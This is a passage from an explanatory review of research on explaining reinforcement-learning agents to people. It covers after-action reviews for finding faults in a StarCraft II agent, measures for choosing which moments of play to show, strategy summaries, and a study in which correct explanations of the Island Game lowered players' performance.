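The prediction test was demanding because people saw each explanation only after answering and then had to apply it to a different situation, as viewers of a real game must. The causal-graph study did find better predictions, but its viewers could ask questions and get short answers, whereas Anderson and colleagues showed people nearly everything the agent used. They recommend giving explanations on demand.

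### A review procedure from the army

The same researchers then changed how people used an explanation, as well as what it contained. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues start from the question of when a person would want an AI to make decisions for them. To answer it, the person needs to know where the agent goes wrong.

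The US Army devised the after-action review to assess human decisions, for example in training sessions. Hospitals and emergency services have since adopted versions of it. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the method for assessing AI agents. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, argue that without a fixed procedure, people may reach different assessments of the same agent just because they followed different steps.

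In the adapted version, a facilitator defines the domain and explains the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the agent then says what happened, why, and what they learned from it. After the last decision, the assessor draws conclusions from all of them. Participants in early studies told Dodge and colleagues that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, but these studies did not compare it with assessing an agent without it.

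In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues made that comparison with 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an agent play a custom StarCraft II game called Tug-of-War. Each player has a base in each of two lanes and buys buildings that produce soldiers, who march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player who owns the weakest one loses.

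This agent uses search. One neural network ranks the possible actions, another predicts the state that would follow from both players' actions, and a third estimates who would win from there. All participants saw part of the search tree, with the two best actions, a middling one and the two worst. They also saw the chance of winning split into parts, one for each way the game could end. For each of the four bases, a bar showed the chance that it would fall and the chance that it would be the weakest survivor.

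The explanations for two rounds contained ten known faults. The researchers had found them in the agent's real predictions and exaggerated those that were hard to see. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would gain two soldiers called immortals, though the enemy had only one building that could make them, at a rate of one a round. In another, the agent gave one action a more than 99 per cent chance of winning and a nearly identical action a 0.1 per cent chance.

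| Result | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences are significant, though the last only narrowly (p = 0.046). Every fault was found by a larger share of the review group, and on average this group found about three times as many of the faults. Khanna and colleagues say that the review group was about six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

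The share of correct reports rose, which would not be expected if people had found more faults by luck simply because they reported more problems. It is harder to tell which part of the procedure helped. The review group answered extra questions about why the agent had acted and what they would change. They could also label the problems they found, and they had to finish one row of the search tree before starting another. That last rule might have been enough on its own, because it made people search systematically.

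Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults. The low share of correct reports is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem counted as one, but then marked sensible complaints about the agent's strategy as wrong if they weren't among the ten faults.

The study also shows that faithful explanations can help people find an agent's mistakes. Participants could spot the impossible second immortal because they saw the agent's own prediction. A program that wrote plausible reasons for each purchase, as the chess commentators do for moves, would probably have hidden the mistake.

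### Choosing which moments to show

Khanna and colleagues knew where the faults were and chose the two rounds for their participants accordingly. Someone assessing an unfamiliar agent needs another way to choose what to review. HIGHLIGHTS picks states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. The toolkit in *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) scores every moment on up to seven measures of "interestingness".

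One measure is the agent's confidence. If it has $n$ possible actions with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, its confidence is

$$C=1-2J,\qquad J=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

Confidence is 1 if the agent is certain of one action and −1 if it gives all of them the same probability. A viewer might want to see moments of low confidence because the agent may need more training there. Another measure, incongruity, is high when the reward and the new situation are better or worse than the agent expected from its value estimate.

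"Riskiness" is meant to measure how much harm a wrong action would do. Some agents produce only a policy, without a value for each action, so for them the toolkit uses the gap between the two highest action probabilities. An agent may strongly prefer a move just because it is obvious, and that moment would score as risky even if nothing was at stake. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that this version usually gives results similar to those for confidence.

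They tried the toolkit on a StarCraft II combat task, where the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. If it captures a building called a starport, it usually receives aircraft that the command centre's defenders can't shoot down. The agent destroyed the command centre in 36 per cent of 1,000 games. Its value estimate was high only when it had the aircraft, and incongruity peaked when they arrived or when the enemy received reinforcements. A summary of the agent's play could reasonably start with those moments.

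Sequeira and Gervasio did not test this toolkit on users, but they had shown people short video clips chosen with an earlier version. They report that some measures conveyed an agent's abilities better than others, and that a variety of measures helped people understand what the agent could do.

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that summarises whole games rather than selected moments. The program groups similar games, then searches for statements in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. It favours statements that are true much more often of the agent's games than of games played at random.

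They first applied the method to a program whose rules they had written themselves, so they knew the right answers. In one group of games, the method found that the program attacked the command centre with aircraft while its ground units stayed still. This pattern appeared in every game in the group and almost never in random play, and it followed from the written rules. This is good evidence that the method can recover a strategy from behaviour.

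Nobody had such a list of rules for the trained agent. In one group of games, its units wandered around the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the agent was indecisive without aircraft, because the search would otherwise have found a purpose. But the search can find only purposes that its vocabulary can express. The researchers checked the summaries against the written rules and replays they watched themselves, so their evaluation does not show whether other viewers would understand the summaries.

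People can also draw conclusions from clips of an agent in training. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) showed people recruited online six videos of a "robot" learning two tasks, one of which was finding its way across a grid. The researchers wanted to confirm four themes that a smaller study had found in people's inferences. This is useful groundwork for designing explanations, but it doesn't test whether an explanation improves on watching alone.

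### A correct explanation that made players worse

The 2026 viewer tests of chess motifs and of causal graphs for MicroRTS did not establish a clear benefit. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that an explanation can also do harm.

They began with noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories, and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but players are unlikely to notice.

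A program used inductive logic programming to learn rules for winning. The rules refer to pairs, where a pair is two territories of a winning combination whose third is still free. The researchers turned the rules into text and pictures that explained why one move was right and another wrong.

They recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Everyone answered 15 questions, studied nine examples with the correct moves, and answered 15 more questions. Half of the 58 also saw the explanations with the examples.

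| Position | Rule for the right move | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a winning combination | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent's block leaves a position you can win in two | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. With three comparisons, a p-value of 0.028 is not very convincing. A second group, made up of students, had only nine people in the analysis, which was too few to help.

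Ai and colleagues propose two conditions that an explanation has to meet, which they call a cognitive window. The rule must be simple enough for people to learn. They measure this by how many rules of the same length a learner would have to choose between. If a rule has $n$ clauses, the number is

$$m^{n}p^{(1+j)n}$$

where $m$ is the number of patterns a clause can follow, $p$ is the number of basic ideas available, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game $m$ is 4, $p$ is 2 and $j$ is 2, so every extra clause multiplies the number by 32. Four clauses allow about a million rules and seven allow about 34 billion. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. In written answers, participants from the online group seldom described more than two clauses of it, and the students seldom more than four. Ai and colleagues think that people learned part of the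 rule and applied it wrongly.

The other condition is that using the rule takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move doesn't meet this condition, because a player can see the winning move just as easily without it. Counting pairs saves effort when the win is two moves away, because the player no longer has to imagine every reply.

These conditions fit the results, but the researchers used the same experiment to estimate the limits on learning. The three-move positions also differ from the others in more than the length of the rule. An independent test would vary the length of the explanation while keeping the positions the same.

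The older saliency maps that lowered chess players' scores had marked the wrong pieces, but the rules in the Island Game were correct and were the program's own. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still leave people worse at finding the move the program would play. Ai and colleagues suggest dividing a long rule into smaller goals and teaching the simplest ones first.
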